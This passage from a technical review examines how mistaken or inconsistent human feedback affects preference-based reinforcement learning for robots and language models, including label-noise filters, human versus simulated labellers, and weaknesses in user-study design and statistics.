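The mistake teacher is equally likely to err on every comparison, but people err more when two clips look alike or when an important object is hard to see. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME against eight error patterns of this kind on three simulated walking robots.

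When 10% of labels were wrong, errors that followed a pattern led to lower average final rewards than evenly spread errors in 20 of 24 cases (83%). The count was 11 at a 20% error rate, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Patterned errors are therefore harder to filter more often than not, but the tendency is uneven, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between the five runs in each case.

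The harm from mistaken labels depends a good deal on which comparisons the teacher gets wrong. At a 40% error rate, the Walker scored 360 when the errors fell on pairs with nearly the same movements, compared with 120 when they were spread evenly. Similar movements usually earn similar rewards, so reversing their order misleads the network only slightly. At a 30% error rate, the HalfCheetah robot scored 182 when the errors fell on the pairs the network was least certain about, compared with 473 when they were spread evenly. RIME is poorly suited to catching these errors because it looks for labels that contradict a confident prediction. The simulated teacher also mislabeled every selected pair, whereas a Boltzmann teacher is right at least half the time, even on close comparisons.

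Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter, and report that RIME came first in 6% of cases with the HalfCheetah, 37% with the Walker and 44% with the Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each come first in 25% of cases, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against the filter. SURF, one of the other methods, creates extra labels from its own predictions and often did worst, probably because this multiplies the teacher's errors.

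In another test, vision-language models acted as teachers by comparing images. The smallest, the now dated Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 45.8% of comparisons wrong in a pole-balancing task. The agent still learned to balance the pole fairly well, scoring −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's wrong answers were about nearly identical images. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the errors will do.

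### Mistakes, or a different idea of the task?

The highest rates in these studies come from people. Yang and colleagues checked two sets of human comparisons for Adroit, a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen, against the reward function that comes with the task. The labels contradicted the reward function in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues call this noise and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their results.

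Accidental slips are unlikely to explain such rates. Close calls could raise the rate to one half, but not above it except by chance. If the rates are really above one half, the labellers must have been judging by something that often favours the wrong answer. They may have systematically misjudged the movements or had a different idea of what the hand should do.

The reference reward can also differ from what a person would want. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large joint forces from their simulated tasks, because people watching a video cannot see those forces. In one task, a four-legged robot learned better from people's feedback than from a program whose feedback followed the reference reward exactly. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped. In a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards passing other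 cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score.

Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 and 89 on the two robot-hand datasets, compared with 76 and 75 for an earlier method called DPPO. Both methods learned something useful from data in which most labels were supposedly wrong, but they may not have learned it from the labels. In the pen tasks, Yang and colleagues' method also imitates the recorded movements. Agents can also do well on this family of datasets even when the reward is wrong, a known problem that Yang and colleagues avoided in their main experiments by choosing other tasks. Training again with shuffled labels would show how much the labels contributed.

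Cheng and colleagues' test with people raises the same question. Five students with no robotics background compared clips of the one-legged robot and were told only that it should do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons. By the formula used earlier for yes-or-no labels, 100 labels with 40% random errors carry about as much evidence as five labels with 10% errors. That would be very little for learning a backflip, so many of the disagreements probably concerned close calls or reflected a different view of what counts as a good attempt.

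As with repeated pushes, repeating a question would help distinguish a slip from a different idea of the task. If several people agree with one another but not with the reference reward, the reward may be the wrong standard, although they could also share a misperception.

A filter or a corrected loss cannot make this distinction, because it treats any label that departs from the common pattern as an error. If one labeller in ten wants the robot to move slowly and the others want it to move fast, the network will probably learn that faster is better. Kim and colleagues therefore look for patterns within each person's labels. Their method, PREC, sorts people into a few groups and learns a reward function for each. It repeatedly assigns each person to the reward function that best explains their labels, then retrains each function mainly on the labels of the people assigned to it. A minority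 whose labels consistently reflect a different preference can get its own reward function, and scattered mistakes have little effect on the grouping.

PREC was tested with 30 simulated users who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy use. Errors modelled on B-Pref changed 16% or 28% of the labels. PREC generally served the users better than one shared reward function or a separate one for each user. However, it would treat a misperception shared by a whole group as a preference.

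### Wrong labels in training language models

Language model developers face the same problem when people compare two written answers. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies the corrected loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward network. The corrected version was more robust to wrong labels than ordinary DPO in tests on film reviews and on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

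A single error rate fits poorly if some answers are harder to judge than others. Xu and colleagues estimate the probability that each label is reversed, using the answers' length, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model rates them. They reversed 40% of the labels in one dataset and trained a small language model on it. The model then identified the better answer 70.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for the corrected loss. However, they used the same kind of formula to choose which labels to reverse as their method uses to detect reversals. With no added errors, the method's lead over the next best was only 2.3 percentage points.

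Errors on close calls seem to do less harm here too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and added errors according to the Boltzmann formula. As the number of comparisons grew, performance followed the same trend even when these errors changed about a third of the labels, although reaching a given level of performance may take more comparisons.

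Real annotators' error rates are hard to measure because the usual evidence is how often annotators disagree. In the project mentioned at the start, researchers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If each comparison had one right answer and the researchers erred independently, each would have been wrong about 16% of the time. The true error rate would be lower if some disagreements were differences of taste, and higher if the researchers tended to make the same errors.

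## How are these methods tested with people, and how far can the results be trusted?

Researchers can count a person's mistakes only if they know the right answers, so in most experiments with human teachers they tell the person which task to teach. Woodward and Wood gave each teacher a card describing the goal. Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct, so they knew whether the robot had a feature that could explain each push.

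### The usual experiment

The participant hears what the task is, practises with the robot and then teaches the task to two or more versions of the robot. The versions look the same but learn differently. Their order usually varies between participants, so that practice and tiredness don't favour one version. Afterwards the robot performs what it has learned, the researchers score the performance, and the participant fills in a questionnaire.

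Studies can't always vary the order in which people try the methods. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people taught a learner to sort objects into bins, with and without a signal that showed where it predicted the next object would go. The version without the signal always came first, because people who had already seen the signal would have known how the learner worked. A practice task reduced the effect of experience, but people may still have taught better the second time simply because they had done it before. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by training two learners at once for each labeller and shuffling the clips, so the labeller never knew which learner a query came from.

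Researchers then measure some of the following, each of which misses something:

- **Task recovery** is the share of lessons in which the robot ends up with the right task. It can hide errors that the test doesn't expose. Shah and colleagues' robot set every table correctly, although its top formula was wrong for 11 of the 27 people.
- **Regret** is the reward of the best possible behaviour minus the reward of the learned behaviour, both scored with the intended reward function. It distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, but it depends on the test scenes. A robot that wrongly avoids cups as well as laptops has no regret until a cup is in the way.
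- **Effort and time** fall when the robot learns quickly, but also when the person gives up or trusts the robot too much. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024), people gave an assistive arm less input when it displayed its belief about their goal, although the learning algorithm was the same.
- **Questionnaire ratings** record what people noticed. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, had to leave one of their five rating scales out of the analysis. It combined "the robot learned from my answers and improved" with "the robot kept asking things I thought it already knew" (reversed), and the two answers had a reliability of only 0.25, against a usual minimum of 0.7.

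The table compares the designs of the main studies.

| Study | People | Task | Signal | Compared with | Teacher's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward and Wood | 22 | Place one ball at a set distance from another | One approval key | Robot under hidden human control | Natural |
| Loftin and colleagues | Volunteers, 227 sessions | Train a cartoon dog to chase rats | Reward, punishment or silence | Other learning algorithms | Natural |
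| Shah and colleagues | 27 | Set a table | Two demonstrations, three marks | Nothing | Natural, not counted |
| Jonnavittula and Losey | 10 | Three robot arm tasks | Joystick demonstrations | Two other methods | Provoked by awkward controls |
| Bobu and colleagues | 12 | Carry a cup | Pushes | Robot that always trusts pushes | Natural |
| Habibian and colleagues | 10, then 10 more | Stack, mark and sort | Comparisons | Robot that only seeks information | Natural, not counted |
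| Cheng and colleagues | 5 | Backflip | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Natural |
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | 12 | Move an arm among objects | Typed corrections | ALGAE and MFE | Natural wording |
| Griffith and colleagues | None | Pac-Man and Frogger | "Right" and "wrong" labels | Three other methods | Simulated |

### Ten students, counted thirty times

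Most of these studies have few participants, and in many the participants are mostly students. Huang and colleagues tested a real robot with 17 students and ask readers to treat the results as trends. If 12 people each teach two robots, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times its standard deviation across people, which is a large effect. So a non-significant result in such a study is little evidence that two methods are equally good.

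Repeated measurements can make a small study look larger than it is. Hoegerman and colleagues had ten people operate a real robot arm in three settings, with and without the display. Their test of the difference in input has 29 degrees of freedom, which means it treats the 30 pairs of measurements as if they came from 30 people. A test with one pair per person would have nine degrees of freedom. Someone who likes to stay in control will probably do so in all three settings, so the test understates the uncertainty.

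Wang and colleagues analysed the timing of about 1,950 corrections from 60 people. They acknowledge that treating the corrections as independent may have inflated their statistics. If corrections by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,950 corrections would carry about as much information as 270 independent ones when comparing groups of people.

### Tasks that nobody had to choose

Giving participants a card that states the goal removes one common cause of inconsistent feedback, uncertainty about what they want. Habibian and colleagues instead let people teach a robot their own preferences in a dish-stacking task. One of the ten participants changed their preferences several times during the lesson, so the researchers could not say when the robot had learned them. Others didn't know how to answer when one trajectory had the right height and the other stacked the dishes correctly.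 A learner that models mistakes with an error rate would treat their answers as noise, although they came from uncertainty and not from pressing the wrong button.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that labellers outside the laboratory don't have a reward function to consult. In one of its experiments, people learned to judge clips by a particular rule and then compared 50 pairs. Their answers followed the rule more closely than those of people without the training (p < 0.01). Training people to judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip fell short of the best possible, led to near-optimal learned behaviour more often. Training them to add up the reward within each clip worked comparatively poorly. Some of the apparent noise in people's feedback therefore depends on their instructions, so a method tested with carefully instructed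 people may encounter quite different errors elsewhere.

### Too few mistakes to compare

A study can test robustness to mistakes only if people make some, and careful people in short sessions don't make many. In the table-setting study, each person marked three executions. If 10% of the marks were wrong, the whole study would contain about eight wrong marks, and about 20 of the 27 people would have made none, so their lessons couldn't show whether the method recovers from a wrong mark.

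The harm from labelling mistakes varies between tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of the time. When the researchers gave simulated annotators the same error rates, the mistakes had little effect in most games but significantly worsened results in Montezuma's Revenge. A study that tests only one easy task could therefore wrongly conclude that mistakes hardly matter.

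Researchers can produce more errors in people's feedback by making the controls awkward or by reversing labels afterwards. They then know exactly what went wrong, but they have also chosen the kind of error, usually one their method can handle.

### Programs in place of people

Much of the research uses simulated teachers instead of people because, as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues explain, user studies are costly and complex. Simulated teachers can also answer thousands of questions. But the ones Lee and colleagues designed start from the same Boltzmann formula as most of the learners, so a learner can do well with them because they match its assumptions.

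In Habibian and colleagues' work, for example, the robot chose questions using a model of what people infer from them, and the simulated people made inferences with the same model. The simulation could show that the algorithm worked if the model was right, but only the studies with real people could test the model.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists three differences between its simulated labels and human ones. People find it easier to rank behaviours than to give exact scores, they label a smaller share of the data because their time is expensive, and they make errors.

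Direct comparisons of human and simulated labels give mixed results. On most of their simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. However, they ran each task once with human labels and five times with simulated ones, and one of the researchers supplied the human labels for two of the eight tasks. In *MENTOR* (2024), human and simulated labels disagreed 10% to 20% of the time, but robots learned at similar rates from both. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the competing methods did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones, so the source of the labels can change which method appears better.

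The most detailed comparison of human and simulated labels is by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using ten rounds of clip comparisons for each task. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. A total of 2,033 people from 46 countries took part. The simulated labeller always chose the clip with the higher reference reward. The table gives the reward the robot earned with human labels and then with simulated ones, each as a share of what it earned when it trained directly on the reference reward.

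| Stage | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after one round, on the same clips | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| After the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Human labels worked better than simulated ones at the start, although the two matched only 58% to 75% of the time. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this was because people could call two clips equal, which the simulated labeller never did in that round. Human labels worked worse at the end, when the robot was close to the target behaviour, and the researchers conclude that people could no longer guide it as precisely.

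Accidental mistakes can't explain the gap at the end. Even if each person had been wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 50 would have been wrong on well under 1% of pairs. People also agreed with one another more in the last round than in the first. Guessing between similar-looking clips would have reduced agreement, so it seems more likely that people shared a standard that differed from the reference reward. The robot that learned to "walk" from human labels was running, with both feet off the ground at times. The score also favours the simulated labeller because both use the same reward function.

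The researchers then tried keeping only the comparisons on which people agreed most. After one round, the robot scored 0.56 at walking with these comparisons and 0.87 with a random selection of the same size. Disputed comparisons were evidently worth keeping, so methods that remove them as errors risk losing useful feedback.

### Consistent teachers, unequal results

An error model assumes that a robot will learn the task if the feedback is consistent enough. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues tested this assumption with the card game Set in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025). Each card has a number, shape, colour and fill, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if each property is either the same on all three cards or different on all three.

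The researchers used data from 36 people, 27 of them students. Each person tried to find the only set among 12 cards, saw the solution, and then watched a robot attempt the same board. The person gave the robot a score from 1 to 10 after each attempt. The robot made 34 attempts across eight boards in a prepared sequence and didn't learn during the session.

A wrong attempt can be close to the solution in two ways. It can contain some of the right cards (c, from 0 to 2), and it can satisfy the rule for some of the properties (f, from 0 to 3). The researchers fitted a simple formula to each person's scores:

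score = constant + weight on c × c + weight on f × f

On average, the formula explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores. Nine people gave significant weight only to the right cards, seven only to the properties, and 20 to both. As a result, two teachers can score the same attempt very differently. If the robot picks two right cards, but the three cards satisfy the rule for only one property, a teacher who counts cards might give it 7 and one who counts properties might give it 3.

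The researchers then used each person's formula to score 10 million computer-generated boards, reduced to eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on the scores from each formula. Each network had to find the set on 1,000 new boards. The networks succeeded on 62.9% of boards on average, ranging from 3.2% for the worst to 100% for the best. Picking three of the eight cards at random would succeed 1.8% of the time.

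Mistakes in scoring can't explain these differences, because the networks learned from the formulas, which are always consistent, and not from the people's actual scores. The strategies also have the same goal. Only a correct set has all three right cards and satisfies the rule for all four properties, so it gets the highest score from anyone who rewards either kind of progress. The strategies differed in how easily this type of network could learn from their partial credit. Familiarity with machine learning, AI or the game made no significant difference, although 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate one.

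A robot that assumes a single scoring strategy could mistake a difference in strategy for unreliability. A learner that estimated each person's weights, as the researchers did, would presumably have much less trouble. The result may also depend on the network.

### How a robot's skill and movements change corrections

In the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, people let a poor robot's errors pass more often than a good robot's. The researchers also varied how the robot moved. An efficient path led almost straight to the target, a "legible" path exaggerated its direction so an observer could recognise the target early, and an "illegible" path headed towards other targets first. Combining two levels of skill with three kinds of movement gave six groups of ten people. Each person supervised 64 attempts to place a shape.

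The researchers expected legible movements to help people judge whether the robot would succeed, but found no significant effect. The robot's skill did affect when people stepped in, and they corrected the good robot earlier. With legible movements, an average of 16.1% of the path remained when people corrected the good robot, compared with 4.4% for the poor robot. With efficient movements, the figures were 14.2% and 4.6%. A robot that uses the timing of a correction to infer the goal should therefore account for its recent record.

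People who pushed harder also tended to correct more precisely, but the relationship was weak, so a strong push is an unreliable sign of a precise correction. The relationship was significantly weaker when the poorly performing robot moved legibly than when it moved efficiently.

People missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. This is a problem for any teacher model that assumes a constant error rate. The problem would probably be bigger with a robot that really learned, because the robot's skill would also change during the lesson.

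The paper's own results cast doubt on its advice that designers be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is highly skilled. The advice rests on the share of uncorrected attempts that would have failed, which the paper gives as 7.1% for the good robot and 4.1% for the poor one, but these figures don't fit its other results. Each person saw the poor robot head for 48 failures and 16 successes, and people missed 11.3% of the failures on average. That leaves about five uncorrected failures alongside about 16 successes, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. The same calculation for the good robot, where people missed 2.8% of the failures, gives about 1%, so silence was much less reliable with the poor robot.

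The comparison of missed corrections is sounder than the timing results because it uses one figure per person. It also fits the evidence in another study. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about what an agent could do significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs.

### Knowing when to stop teaching

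Habibian and colleagues asked whether people can tell from a robot's questions what it has learned. Suppose a robot has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and doesn't stack them. The robot learns about height from the answer, but the person may conclude that the robot also hasn't learned to stack.

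The researchers assumed that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. A feature that stays the same in both trajectories seems settled, and one that varies seems uncertain. Their robot chose the question with the highest value of

expected information gain + λ × probability the person gives to what the robot has really learned

The number λ sets the weight the robot gives to being understood. As the robot learns more, it has less information left to gain, so its questions increasingly serve to show what it has learned.

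In an online study, 50 people watched sets of three questions chosen only to reveal what the robot knew. They correctly identified which of three preferences the robot was unsure about, whether it was unsure about one or two. Another 50 people did equally well whether the questions varied both uncertain features at once or one at a time. Neither group saw ordinary questions, so these studies don't show that ordinary questions mislead people.

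The in-person studies compared the combined questions with questions chosen only for information. Ten people taught a robot arm three tasks by answering eight questions for each. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing. They rated the learned behaviour similarly in both conditions (p = 0.23), but a test with ten people could easily have missed a moderate difference.

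Ten more people taught two modified tasks. In one, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 purely informative questions, people were unsure about everything, including the two preferences the robot had learned. After 12 combined questions, they recognised that the robot had learned those two but not the cup preference.

In the other task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions. People who answered the combined questions stopped after about six, while those who answered the informative ones never stopped before the limit of 12. Someone who keeps answering after the robot has learned the task has more chances to make a mistake and may pay less attention.

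Huang and colleagues found similar benefits when a learner predicted each of the teacher's actions. Among 87 people online, the predictions often made the teacher's estimate of what the learner knew more accurate. The predictions improved learning only when the learner started with a wrong idea of the task that it could correct. When a real robot showed its predictions by looking at a bin, only nine of the 17 students teaching it understood what the gaze meant, and only those nine taught better.

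### A test of robustness to mistakes

None of the studies in the table isolates the benefit of allowing for mistakes. To do that, an experiment would have to keep the teacher's signals the same and change only the learner.

A study could start by recording lessons in which the robot follows a prepared sequence of actions, as in the card game and the shape-sorting study, so that the feedback signals don't depend on either learner. People should choose the task from a list and write it down before the lesson, so that the researchers know the intended task without having imposed it.

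Right after the lesson, each person would watch the recording and say whether they had meant each signal, marking the others as slips, misunderstandings or changes of mind. Asking about every signal, or at least a random sample, is important because asking only about suspicious ones would miss mistakes that looked plausible. Woodward and Wood labelled every press afterwards, but don't mention asking the teachers to confirm the labels.

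The researchers would then replay each recording through three learners:

1. one with an error rate close to zero;
2. the same learner with an error rate estimated from other people's lessons;
3. the learner with the near-zero error rate, but with the confirmed slips corrected.

The difference between the first two is the benefit of the error model. The third shows how much harm the slips do in total. Lessons without slips show how much the extra caution slows learning.

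The researchers should also choose the number of people in advance. Suppose each lesson has 20 signals and 3% of signals are slips, so about 46% of lessons contain at least one slip. Suppose also that the error model recovers the right task in 30% of those lessons, or 14% of all lessons, but loses it through excess caution in another 3% of all lessons. The study would then need about 110 people for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. That is roughly nine times as many as in a typical robot study, but each person would teach only one lesson.

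A replay can't show how people react when a robot acts on their mistake, or how well the robot recovers by asking another question. Testing this requires live lessons in which people are randomly assigned to a robot with or without the error model. Both robots would need to display what they have learned in the same way, because the display alone can change how much input people give.
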